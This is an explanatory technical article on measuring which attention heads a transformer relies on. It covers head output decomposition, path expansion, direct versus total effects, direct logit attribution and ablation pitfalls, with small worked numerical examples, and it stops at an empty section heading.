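# Measuring Which Attention Heads a Transformer Relies On

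## What an attention head adds to the network

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Researchers at Google published the design in 2017, and most large language models still follow it. Its distinctive part is the attention head, which gathers information from earlier positions in the text and brings it to the current one. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers use as a standard test subject, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. The larger of the two open-weight models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 2,304 heads, 64 in each of its 36 layers.

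The heads in one layer run in parallel, and none uses another's output. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that this lets a researcher switch off one head while the others keep working. Researchers do this to learn which heads a behaviour depends on, but to interpret the result they need to know fairly exactly what the head was contributing.

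### From token to logits

For the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the sensible next word is "Mary". A transformer given this prompt first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers. (GPT-2 also adds a vector that encodes the position.) From then on, every position has its own running vector, and each layer changes that vector only by adding to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Components read from the stream and add their results back to it, while the stream itself does no processing.

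Each layer makes two additions, one from its attention heads and one from an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which is a pair of weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Leaving normalization aside for a moment, one layer does this at position $t$:

$$x_t^{\text{mid}} = x_t + \text{Attn}(x_1,\dots,x_t), \qquad x_t^{\text{next}} = x_t^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_t^{\text{mid}})$$

The MLP works on each position separately, and only attention carries information between positions. In a decoder-only model (the GPT type), information moves only forward, because each position has access only to itself and earlier positions. The embedding of the final "to" contains nothing about Mary, so if the residual stream at that position holds information about her by the last layer, at least one attention head brought it there.

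Normalization keeps the numbers in a workable range. In current models, each attention layer and each MLP reads a rescaled copy of the stream, while the stream itself stays unscaled. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the two usual versions. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and gpt-oss use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries. If the divisor is held fixed, normalization is a linear map plus a constant, which the analyst can fold into the neighbouring weight matrices. But the divisor depends on the whole vector, so what each component adds to the stream slightly changes the scale of all the other components' contributions.

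After the last layer, the network applies one more normalization and then the unembedding, a matrix that holds one vector $u_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary. The dot product $\ell_i = u_i \cdot x$ is that token's score, or logit. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities $p_i$ by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Much of the work on heads tracks the logit difference, the score of the correct next token minus the score of a chosen wrong one:

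$$\ell_i - \ell_j = (u_i - u_j)\cdot x = \log p_i - \log p_j$$

The second equality holds because the softmax total is the same for both tokens and cancels. The first equality makes the quantity convenient because, as *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) notes, it is a projection of the stream onto a single direction, and projecting a sum is the same as projecting each term and adding the results.

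### The computation inside a head

A head first multiplies the (normalized) stream vector at each position by three learned matrices, giving a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. These are short vectors, of length $d_h$, often 64 or 128. For a head $h$ at position $t$ the rest goes as follows, in the form that Go and Park (2026), in *PeekKV*, use:

$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{j'\le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_{j'}/\sqrt{d_h})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{j\le t}\alpha_{t,j}\,v_j$$

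The head takes the dot product of the query at the current position with the key at every available position, and a softmax turns the results into attention weights. The head then averages the values using those weights. This average $o_t$ has only $d_h$ entries, so the output projection $W_O$ maps it back to the width of the residual stream.

The usual textbook presentation obscures the individual head at this point. It stacks the averages from all $H$ heads into one long vector and multiplies the stack by a single large matrix, which looks like a step that blends the heads together for good. Elhage and colleagues observe that one can cut the matrix into blocks of columns, one block per head, and that the product is then a plain sum:

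$$W_O\,[\,o^{(1)};\dots;o^{(H)}\,] = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^{(h)}\,o^{(h)}$$

Summing the terms $W_O^{(h)}o^{(h)}$ over all heads gives exactly the same result as the stacked form, which is common because one large multiplication runs faster than many small ones. Each term is a vector as wide as the residual stream, and "head output" refers to this vector from here on.

### Two heads, three dimensions

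A model small enough to calculate by hand illustrates all of this. Its stream has three dimensions, and its text is the three tokens "Mary", "John", "to". The stream vectors entering the attention layer are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The model has two heads, A and B, with $d_h = 1$, so each query, key and value is a single number. It has no MLP and, at first, no normalization.

At "to", both heads have the query 1. Head A's keys for the three tokens are 2.08, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are 8, 1 and 1, which gives attention weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Its values are 1, −1 and 0, so their weighted average is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Multiplying this by head A's slice of the output matrix, the column (2, −1, 0), gives the head output (1.4, −0.7, 0).

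Head B's keys are 0, 2.08 and 0, so most of its weight falls on "John". Its values are 0, 1 and 0, so their weighted average is 0.8, and multiplying that by its slice (0, 0.5, 1) gives (0, 0.4, 0.8).

Let the unembedding vectors be (1, 0, 0.5) for "Mary" and (0, 1, 0.5) for "John". Then:

| Added to the stream at "to" | Vector | Mary logit | John logit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "to" | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
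| Head A | (1.4, −0.7, 0) | 1.4 | −0.7 | 2.1 |
| Head B | (0, 0.4, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Sum | (1.4, −0.3, 1.8) | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.7 |

A logit difference of 1.7 makes "Mary" about five and a half times as probable as "John". Head A alone contributes more than 1.7, and head B reduces the difference. Head B's largest output, the 0.8 in the third dimension, doesn't affect the difference because it raises both names' logits by 0.4.

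The middle entry of the attention layer's combined output is −0.3, which is −0.7 from head A plus 0.4 from head B. Zeroing that entry removes only part of each head's contribution. This mistake is easy to make in real code. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes it for GPT-2, where zeroing a head-sized slice of the layer's output removes a mixture of all heads, but zeroing the same slice of the stacked vector, before the projection, removes exactly one.

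If RMSNorm is added before the unembedding, the effect of each row in the table depends on the other rows, because they all contribute to the vector whose root mean square is the divisor. That divisor is 1.33, so the difference shrinks from 1.7 to 1.28. Removing head B would lower the divisor to 1.07 and raise the difference to 1.96. Subtracting head B's share but keeping the old divisor predicts only 1.58.

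### Where a head looks and what it writes

A head's four matrices do two separate jobs. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ appear only in the attention weights, and only as the product $W_Q^\top W_K$. This product is the head's QK part, which determines which positions the head takes information from. $W_V$ and $W_O^{(h)}$ appear only in what the head writes, as the product $W_O^{(h)}W_V$. This product is the head's OV part, which determines what vector results from attending to a given position.

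Suppose that head A's attention weights on the two names in the small model were swapped, and everything else, including the OV part, stayed the same. Its average would become −0.7, its output (−1.4, 0.7, 0), and its contribution to the logit difference −2.1. A plot of the attention weights alone would show that the head's attention had moved from one name to the other, but not whether this helps or hurts "Mary".

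Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two parts separately with a thought experiment in which a model is run once to record its attention weights, then again with those weights frozen. If the model has only attention layers and no normalization, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, so all the nonlinearity comes from determining where to attend. In real models, which also have MLPs, freezing the weights makes each head's output linear in that head's input, but it doesn't make the whole network linear.

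The OV part also confines a head's outputs to a subspace of at most $d_h$ dimensions, because everything the head writes passes through $d_h$ numbers. In gpt-oss, that is 64 of the residual stream's 2,880 dimensions, so two heads can easily write to subspaces where they hardly interfere with each other.

### A head cannot look nowhere

Softmax weights are positive and sum to one. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) points out that a head must therefore distribute all its weight even when none of the available positions holds anything useful to it. Suppose head B's three keys were all equal. Each token would get a third of the weight, and the head would add (0, 0.17, 0.33) to the stream even though its query favored none of them. A head adds almost nothing only if the values it averages are close to zero, cancel out, or vanish in the output projection. Many trained heads achieve this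 by putting most of their weight on the first token, whose value vector is small. A high attention weight is therefore poor evidence that a head contributes anything.

Some designs don't require a head's attention weights to sum to one. In gpt-oss, each head has a learned extra term in the softmax denominator, so its weights over real tokens can sum to less than one, even close to zero.

### When heads share keys and values

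In the original design, every head has its own queries, keys and values. This has become rare because a model generating text must keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values. Raschka, who keeps a public gallery of model architectures, counts 96 of its 138 entries in this family in *Attention Mechanism Distribution*. Another 36 use latent attention, which stores a compressed version of the keys and values, and only four use the original design. Llama 3.1-8B is a typical grouped-query model, with 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads per layer, so four query heads share each set.

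In such a model, each query head still has its own attention weights and its own slice of the output matrix, so the sum above still holds and a researcher can delete a single term from it. Changing the part that heads share affects more than one of them. *QK-Wanda* (2026), on pruning individual weights, notes that deleting a query weight alters one head, while deleting a key weight alters every head in the group. In *Periodic Weak Spots* (2026), where the models have 16 query heads and 4 key-value heads, knocking out one key-value head replaced four head outputs at once. Engineers who prune a model to save memory often want to remove the whole group, and the method in *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) removes a key-value head together with all its query heads. A result about "one head" from this kind of work concerns a group, so it should not be compared directly with a result from removing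 a single query head.

A few recent models change the residual stream. Hyper-connections keep several parallel streams per token and learn how to mix them, and DeepSeek V4 uses a variant, according to Raschka's *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not apply directly to models with several. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) reviews another scheme, in which each block reads a learned weighted average of earlier outputs, so different later blocks can give the same addition different weights.

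### Two test tasks

Research on attention heads repeatedly uses two small tasks, because in both the right answer is unambiguous and must come from earlier in the text.

The first is copying a repeated sequence. The experimenter draws random tokens, shows the whole sequence twice, and checks how well the model predicts the second copy. Knowledge of language doesn't help with random tokens, but the model can predict the second copy by finding the previous occurrence of the current token and repeating what came after it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by two properties on such input: it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence, and its output raises that token's logit. A common score measures only the first property. For a sequence of $N$ tokens shown twice ($N$ = 1,000 in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context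 Learning* (2026)), it is the average attention weight from each position $i$ in the second copy to position $i-N+1$, which holds the token to be copied.

The second task is indirect object identification (IOI), as in the sentence about Mary and John. One name appears twice and the other once, and the model should complete the sentence with the name that appeared once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. The mean logit difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name's average probability was only 49 percent because the model also assigns probability to continuations that are not names, which is one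 reason to measure the logit difference between the two names instead.

At the last position of each of those sentences, 144 heads each add a vector to the stream. In the three-dimensional model, a table was nearly enough to show which additions the result depended on. Finding which additions the 3.56 depends on is harder in GPT-2 small, because later layers use the outputs of earlier heads to compute their own, and much of what the stream carries never passes through a given head.

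## How information gets past a head

A head only adds to the residual stream, so whatever the stream held before the head ran is still part of the sum afterwards, unless a later component writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this, possibly to free up dimensions. The path that carries the stream unchanged past a layer is called a skip connection, or residual connection. Because every layer has one, information can take many routes from the input to the output, and most of these routes bypass any particular head.

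### Expanding the network into paths

Take a model with two attention layers and nothing else, and let $x$ stand for the stream vectors at all positions as they enter the first layer. If the attention weights are constants, everything a layer adds is a linear function of what it reads. Call these functions $A_1$ and $A_2$, and let $I$ be the identity, which is the skip connection. Then:

$$(I + A_2)(I + A_1)\,x = (I + A_1 + A_2 + A_2A_1)\,x$$

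Each term on the right is a route from the embedding to the unembedding. $I$ is the direct route, $A_1$ and $A_2$ each go through one layer, and $A_2A_1$ goes through both, with the second layer acting on what the first layer added. Elhage and colleagues call this kind of rewriting "path expansion".

Since $A_1$ and $A_2$ are sums over heads, $A_2A_1$ splits into one term for every pair of heads. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head, because it has its own attention pattern (the product of the two patterns) and its own OV part (the product of the two OV parts). For example, two heads that each copy from the previous token together copy from two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two back, and they suggest that virtual heads may already move information from two tokens back.

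The expansion is exact only if the whole computation is linear. Attention weights are a problem because the second layer computes them from the stream, so a change in $A_1$'s output also changes $A_2$ itself. MLPs are another. A neuron that outputs $\max(0, z)$ gives 1 for an input of 1 and 0 for an input of −2, but for their sum it gives 0, not 1. Normalization is nonlinear too, because of its divisor. Freezing the attention weights and the divisors at their values from one run leaves only the MLPs in the way. With MLPs in the network, the most one can write for two layers $f_1$ and $f_2$ is:

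$$x + f_1(x) + f_2\big(x + f_1(x)\big)$$

The last term doesn't split into a part for $x$ and a part for $f_1(x)$. But in every ordinary transformer, each component still reads the embedding plus the sum of all earlier outputs.

### Counting paths is not weighing them

If we remove the MLPs and normalization from GPT-2 small and freeze its attention weights, a path through the model has 13 options at each of the 12 layers, because it can go through any one of the 12 heads or none. This gives $13^{12}$ paths, about 23 trillion. For any given head, 12 of the 13 options at its layer avoid it, so 12/13 of all paths, or 92 percent, never go through that head.

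Removing one of a layer's 12 heads eliminates about 8 percent of the paths, but the effect on the output depends on how much those paths carry. Suppose the stream is a single number, and each head multiplies what it reads by 0.01 and adds the result to the stream. Every layer then multiplies the stream by 1.12. Removing one head lowers its layer's factor to 1.11, which leaves 99.1 percent of the output. If that one head instead multiplied its input by 1, its layer's factor would be 2.11, and removing it would leave only 53 percent. The share of paths avoiding the head is 12/13 in both cases.

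The same is true of long paths. About 38 percent of the 23 trillion paths go through a head at every layer, while only 144 go through exactly one head. In the version where every head multiplies its input by 0.01, the paths with a head at every layer together carry less than a hundred-billionth of the input, and the single-head paths together carry 1.44 times the input. Paths in a real transformer carry vectors, so they can also cancel each other or write in directions that don't affect the unembedding's output.

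Elhage and colleagues instead measured by experiment how much paths of each length contribute, keeping the attention patterns frozen throughout. In the first frozen run, they save each head's output and add zero to the stream in its place, so only the direct path from embedding to unembedding contributes to the prediction. In each later run, they add the outputs saved in the run before, which lets in paths one head longer. The drop in loss from one run to the next measures the contribution of the newly added paths. In their two-layer, attention-only model, paths through two heads made little difference, and most of the benefit from heads came from single heads in the second layer. They expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models, where the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of layers.

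### Direct, indirect and total effect

An early head's output can reach the unembedding directly or through later components. The head's direct effect is its effect on the model's output along the direct path. Its indirect effect is its effect through later components, including any change in where later heads attend. The total effect is the full change in the output when the head is changed and everything after it is allowed to respond.

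Take three components in successive layers: head A, head B and an MLP, M. Let A add 2 to the logit difference. Let B add 1 plus half of A's contribution, and let M add 2 minus half of what A and B contribute together. In the intact model, A adds 2, B adds 2 and M adds 0. There are then several ways of removing A:

| Where A's output is missing | A | B | M | Logit difference | Effect of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
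| Nowhere (intact model) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | |
| Only from the final sum | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 (direct) |
| Only from what B and M read | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 | −0.5 (indirect) |
| Everywhere | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 (total) |

The effect is the intact difference minus the altered one, so a positive number means that A helps. The indirect effect of −0.5 is the sum of +1 through B, −1 through M, and −0.5 through B and then M. Direct logit attribution, which projects a head's output onto the token directions, would give A a score of 2, its direct effect, whereas an ordinary ablation would give 1.5, its total effect. Researchers call it self-repair when later components offset part of a loss, as M does here.

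The direct and indirect effects add up to the total because the last step before the logits is a sum, though the final normalization makes this approximate. The indirect effect can't always be divided among routes in the same way. Suppose M instead adds $\max(0,\ 1.5 - 0.5(A+B))$, which is again 0 in the intact model. Hiding A's output from M alone raises M's contribution by 0.5, and hiding it from B alone doesn't change M's contribution. Hiding it from both raises M's contribution by 1. So in a real network, the effects that path patching measures for individual routes may not add up to their combined effect.

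Most of a component's effect can be indirect. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, studied the first MLP of GPT-2 small on prompts that ask for a fact, such as who owns "Yahoo! Tech". In that example, replacing the MLP's output at the last token with its output on another prompt moved the correct answer, "Yahoo", from first to 95th among the model's predictions. They then repeated the replacement across 500 pairs of prompts while holding the late attention layers and MLPs at that position to their outputs from the undisturbed run. Holding them fixed removed 82 percent of the disturbance, measured as the mean squared change in the logit difference.

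If the replaced vector had mostly reached the output directly, holding the later layers fixed would have made little difference. Direct logit attribution ranked this MLP only 11th among the model's 24 attention layers and MLPs, while the replacement test ranked it first. This component was an MLP, but a head in an early layer writes to the same residual stream, and the same later layers read what it writes.

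### The ensemble reading

Researchers studied paths in image recognition networks before they studied them in transformers. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) examines residual networks, in which each block adds its output to a running sum, as a transformer layer does. A network of $n$ blocks has $2^n$ paths, because a path can go through or skip each block, and deleting one block leaves half of them.

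Veit and colleagues trained a residual network with 54 blocks on small photographs and deleted one block at a time without retraining. Almost none of the deletions had a noticeable effect, except that deleting one of the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution reduced accuracy modestly. In a 15-layer network without skip connections, deleting any single layer reduced accuracy to chance. Deleting more blocks from the residual network raised its error smoothly. After ten deletions, only about a thousandth of the paths were left and the error rate was still around 20 percent, though deleting 20 blocks did severe damage. When they swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks instead, the error rose gradually with the amount of reordering.

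They compared this with an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged. Removing one model from an ensemble usually lowers accuracy slightly, and accuracy falls gradually as more are removed.

They next sent the gradient, the signal used in training, backwards along individual paths and found that it shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. More than 95 percent of paths go through 19 to 35 blocks, but almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45 percent of the total. The most numerous paths were evidently not needed for training, since a network trained on a random 23 of its 54 blocks at each step, and so mostly on short paths, ended with an error rate of 5.96 percent, against 6.10 percent for normal training.

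A transformer is only partly like an ensemble. Removing one member of an ensemble doesn't change the others' predictions, because no member takes another's output as input. But paths through a residual network share components, and deleting one component changes the input to every later one. Attention strengthens this dependence, because an earlier head can determine which positions a later head attends to.

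Induction heads are the standard example. In the two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues, a first-layer head copies information about each token one position forward, and induction heads in the second layer use this in their keys to find the token to copy. If the first-layer head is removed, the induction heads still run, and every path through them remains in the path expansion, but they can no longer find the right token. The expansion leaves out this dependence because it takes the attention weights as given. The model's most interesting behaviour can therefore depend on two heads in sequence even though paths through two heads were found to contribute little.

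The deletion results also apply to typical blocks. A smooth average over random deletions can hide a few components that the network can't do without, as the resolution-reducing blocks already suggested. So the ensemble interpretation is a good reason to expect that removing most single heads will hurt performance little, but it doesn't justify assuming this of any particular head.

### Removing the skip connection instead

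If so much gets past a head, the skip connection itself should be costly to remove. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this in a one-layer transformer with four heads that they had trained to add two numbers modulo 113. The input is the two numbers followed by an equals sign, and the model gives its answer at the equals sign. Its loss was $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$, which is nearly perfect. (Loss is the average negative log probability of the right answer, and guessing uniformly among 113 answers gives 4.7.)

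Setting all the heads' outputs to zero raised the loss to 24.3. Setting the skip connection around the heads to zero, with the heads intact, raised it to 19.1. Both losses are far worse than guessing. Removing the skip connection around the MLP left the accuracy unchanged and the loss below $10^{-6}$.

The experiment that gave the figure of 19.1 shows that the skip connection around the heads can be essential to a computation, but not that the information needed for the answer goes through it. The skip connection carries the embedding of the equals sign and its position, which are the same for every sum, so it brings no information about the two numbers. Without it, the MLP loses a constant that its neurons had come to rely on during training. Replacing the skip connection's content with its average over all inputs would have changed nothing, because the content is the same for every input.

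In deeper networks, the skip connection also keeps positions distinguishable. Without it, an attention layer replaces each position's vector with a weighted average of vectors, and repeated averaging makes them all alike. Suppose there are two positions, where the first attends only to itself and the second attends equally to both, and the OV part copies vectors unchanged. Each layer halves the difference between the two vectors, so 0.02 percent of it is left after 12 layers. With the skip connection, the difference relative to the size of the first vector shrinks by only a quarter per layer, so 3 percent is left. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention Is Not All You Need*, proved that the vectors in stacks of attention layers with neither skip connections nor MLPs converge doubly exponentially with depth, under bounds on the size of the weights, which is much faster than in this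 example. They called this rank collapse, since a matrix whose rows are identical has rank one.

Babariya (2026), in *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers*, trained small GPT-style models from scratch with some skip connections missing, so that a layer's output replaced the stream instead of adding to it. Validation loss, where lower is better, came out as follows:

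| Skip connections missing | 10 million parameters | 124 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 4.58 |
| Around the MLPs | 1.58 | 6.04 |
| Around the attention layers | 3.35 | 7.57 |
| Both | 3.36 | 7.58 |

The two model sizes used different texts and vocabularies, so results are comparable only within a column. Removing the skip connections around attention hurt performance about as much as removing all of them. In a related test on the smaller model, Babariya kept those connections, removed the ones around the MLPs, and let each head attend only to its own position, which gave a loss of 2.49. In these runs, a model that couldn't move any information between positions did better than one with full attention but no skip connections around it.

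It is less clear how far to trust these results. An earlier implementation had shown no difference between the two kinds of skip connection, with both partial versions stuck at a loss of about 3.35, and one attempt to reproduce the better result on other hardware gave losses from 2.1 to 3.4. The table's figures come from later, more controlled runs, where repeated seeds agreed closely except for the larger model without skip connections around its MLPs. Training was short, at 3,000 and 20,000 steps. Training a model without a connection also differs from removing one after training. Skip connections help the gradient reach early layers, so part of the damage may be a failure to learn. The modular-addition result is more relevant to what a finished network sends past its heads, even though it comes from a tiny network.

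### When the stream is no longer a plain sum

So far, every layer has read earlier outputs with the same weight of one. The stream tends to grow as more layers add to it, so any one layer's share shrinks. The Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot calls this dilution, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). In 2026, the team proposed a replacement called Attention Residuals.

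González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Memory*, give the formula. Let $v_0$ be the embedding and $v_i$ the output of layer $i$, counting attention layers and MLPs separately. The input to layer $l$ is:

$$a_l = \sum_{i<l} \alpha_{l,i}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{l,i} = \frac{\exp\!\big(q_l \cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_{j<l}\exp\!\big(q_l \cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_j)\big)}$$

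This is attention over depth instead of positions. Each layer has a learned vector $q_l$ and gives more weight to earlier outputs that point in a similar direction to $q_l$. A head's output might therefore reach one later layer with a weight of 0.6 and another with 0.05, and there is no single stream where you can look for it.

Ablation also works differently because, as *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) explains, the same vector $v_i$ serves as both the key and the value, so altering an output can also alter the weights. Suppose a layer reads three sources, the embedding, an attention layer and an MLP, and the exponentials of their scores are 1, 4 and 1. The weights are then 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6. Setting the attention layer's output to zero makes its score 0, whose exponential is 1, so all three weights become 1/3. The embedding and the MLP now have twice their original weight, although their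 outputs haven't changed, and a third of the weight goes to a vector of zeros. Removing a single head from the attention layer changes the direction of the layer's output and so also shifts the weights, usually by less. To measure what the head's own vector contributed, an experimenter would have to hold the weights at their original values, much as Elhage and colleagues froze attention patterns.

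How unequal the weights get depends on the version. Luo, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Delta Attention Residuals*, measured the largest weight at each layer of a 28-layer model. With their reimplementation of the Kimi Team's method, the largest weight fell to about 0.2 in the deep layers. But that reimplementation attends over running sums of outputs, which closely resemble each other, whereas *Depth Memory* describes attention over the outputs themselves. With Luo and colleagues' own version, which attends over the change each block of layers made, the largest weight stayed around 0.6. Their version also keeps the ordinary stream and adds the weighted sum to it, so a head's output reaches a later layer twice, once with weight one and once with a learned weight.

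These designs are now used beyond small experiments. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), an open-weight model with 80 billion parameters, uses Attention Residuals. To save memory, many developers group layers into blocks, add up the outputs within each block as usual, and apply the unequal weights to whole blocks.

With hyper-connections, which use several parallel streams (often four), a layer reads a weighted mixture of the streams, its output goes back to them in learned proportions, and a matrix mixes the streams between layers. From the update rule in *Depth Memory*, one can work out the weight with which layer $i$'s output reaches a later layer $j$:

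$$c_{i\to j} = \big(H_i^{\text{post}}\big)^{\!\top} H_{i+1}^{\text{res}} \cdots H_{j-1}^{\text{res}}\, H_j^{\text{pre}}$$

Here $H^{\text{post}}$ holds the proportions for writing, $H^{\text{pre}}$ holds those for reading, and $H^{\text{res}}$ is the mixing matrix. In an ordinary transformer, a later layer always reads an earlier layer's output with a weight of one. Suppose instead that there are two streams and the mixing matrix moves a tenth of each into the other. If one layer writes only to the first stream and a later layer reads only the second, the weight is 0.1 after one mixing step and 0.18 after two. The network computes all three $H$ terms from the current streams, so here too an ablation can change the weights of other components' outputs.

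*Ablate and Rescue* is an early attempt to measure dependence in such a model, a 781-million-parameter language model with four streams. The researchers first ran the model normally and froze the mixing weights at the values from that run. They then set two streams to zero at a given layer and measured the change in the predicted probabilities with KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Finally, they restored one of the two streams and calculated what share of the change this reversed.

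Restoring only stream 0 undid 81 percent of the damage, and restoring only stream 2 undid 75 percent, averaged over layers. The figures for streams 1 and 3 were less even, at 67 and 82 percent. The paper interprets streams 0 and 2 as redundant, meaning that each holds much of what the other holds, and streams 1 and 3 as lopsided.

The recovery percentages are weaker evidence of redundancy than they appear. For small disturbances, KL divergence grows with the square of the disturbance. If two streams held entirely different information but pushed the logits equally far in the same direction, restoring one would halve the disturbance and cut the divergence by three quarters. The experiment found about that much recovery for streams 0 and 2. Not all the disturbances here were small, so the calculation is only a guide, but a 75 percent recovery isn't enough to distinguish duplicated content from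 different content whose effects add. The difference between streams 1 and 3 is easier to interpret because both figures are fractions of the same quantity, the damage from losing both streams. At most layers, the model evidently relies more on stream 3. Each stream holds contributions from many heads, though, so neither result identifies a head that the model depends on.

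## Reading a head's contribution from the sum and the weights

The measurements that need the least compute leave the network unchanged. A researcher can run the model once and look at where each head attended and what it added to the residual stream, or compare the heads' weight matrices without running the model.

### From attention maps to written vectors

An attention map plots only a head's attention weights over earlier positions, so it leaves out the OV part. Elhage and colleagues partly correct for this by multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector at that position. This shrinks the weight on resting positions such as the first token, and shows how large a vector the head moves from each position. The scaled map still doesn't show whether that vector favors the right answer.

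*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) scores heads by what they write. It uses NoLiMa, a benchmark that hides one relevant sentence in a long text and asks a question whose answer depends on the sentence's meaning. A head's score is the amount it adds to the answer's logit from the relevant sentence, minus what it adds from an equal length of other text. In the paper's illustration, the answer is "Yuki" and two heads read from "Eiffel Tower". One has an attention weight of 0.30 there but adds nothing to the logit of "Yuki", while the other has a weight of only 0.08 and adds 1.3.

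Ablating the 50 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B, by giving each an average query, lowered the overlap between the model's answers and the right ones from 0.401 to 0.000. Ablating the top 50 from the best existing attention-based ranking lowered it only to 0.292. But the two rankings also differ in how they combine positions. When Gema and colleagues put the bare attention weight into their own formula, ablating the top 50 heads lowered the overlap to 0.148, so much of the improvement came from the formula. Across six models, scoring what heads write did better on three, about equally well on two, and worse on Gemma-3-27B.

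Ablation also risks being a circular test, because removing heads that raise the answer's logit will lower that logit almost by construction. Gema and colleagues therefore also ablated the lowest-scoring heads, which they describe as raising the answer's logit from elsewhere in the text, and found little damage. This control is weaker than it looks, because a head that lowers the answer's logit from the relevant sentence also gets a low score, and nobody would expect its removal to hurt.

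### Direct logit attribution

The general form of this measurement is direct logit attribution. The researcher runs the model, saves each head's output at the position of the prediction, and saves the divisor that the final normalization used. Each head output then goes through that normalization alone, with the saved divisor, and the last step is a dot product with the difference of two unembedding vectors:

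$$\text{DLA}(c) = (u_i-u_j)\cdot\left(\gamma\odot\frac{c-\bar c}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the head output, $\bar c$ is the mean of its entries (which RMSNorm doesn't subtract), $\gamma$ is the learned factors, and $\sigma$ is the saved divisor. With $\sigma$ fixed, every step is linear, so the scores of all heads, all MLPs and the embedding, plus any constant terms, add up exactly to the logit difference.

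The three-dimensional model from earlier, with RMSNorm before the unembedding and no learned factors, had a divisor of 1.33 and a logit difference of 1.28. Its contributions are:

| Added to the stream at "to" | Before normalization | Direct logit attribution | True direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "to" | 0 | 0 | −0.52 |
| Head A | 2.1 | 1.58 | 1.66 |
| Head B | −0.4 | −0.30 | −0.68 |
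| Sum | 1.7 | 1.28 | 0.46 |

The last column uses a new divisor for each removal, as in the earlier removal of head B.

The embedding doesn't favor either name, but removing it would raise the logit difference by 0.52 because the divisor would shrink. Unlike the true direct effects, the attributions add up to the logit difference, but only because they don't account for changes in the divisor.

This approximation can be poor in a real model. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared the two quantities for every head of GPT-2 small on 1,000 passages. The average gap was 49 percent of the average direct effect. In a version fine-tuned to work with a constant divisor, the gap was zero, as follows from the algebra. The comparison used the logit of the correct token. The approximation may be better for a logit difference, because rescaling a component shared by all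 the logits changes them equally, and the change cancels when one is subtracted from another.

The ranking of components can also be right when the estimated sizes of their effects are wrong. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) studies how GPT-2 small completes a date range with a later year. For the most important neurons in one late MLP, projection and directly measured effects showed nearly the same pattern and differed mainly in magnitude.

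Contributions are also hard to interpret because they have signs and can cancel. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) split predictions into the contributions of single MLP neurons and single dimensions of heads. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net. At that ratio, if the net is 1, the contributions against add up to 7 and those in favor to 8, for a total of 15 when signs are ignored. A component that adds 0.5 then supplies half of the net but only 3 percent of that total. One prediction rested on between 3,000 and 200,000 components when signs were ignored, but on dozens when contributions were measured against the net.

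Oskin prefers the smaller count and supports it with an experiment on a 12-layer model. The model still produced the same token when eight well-chosen components were kept at the position of the prediction and all other neurons and head dimensions there were set to zero. Keeping eight random components instead never produced the same token in 115 predictions. However, the network still ran normally at all earlier positions, so the eight components could use everything it computed there.

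### Heads that look idle, and heads that look busy

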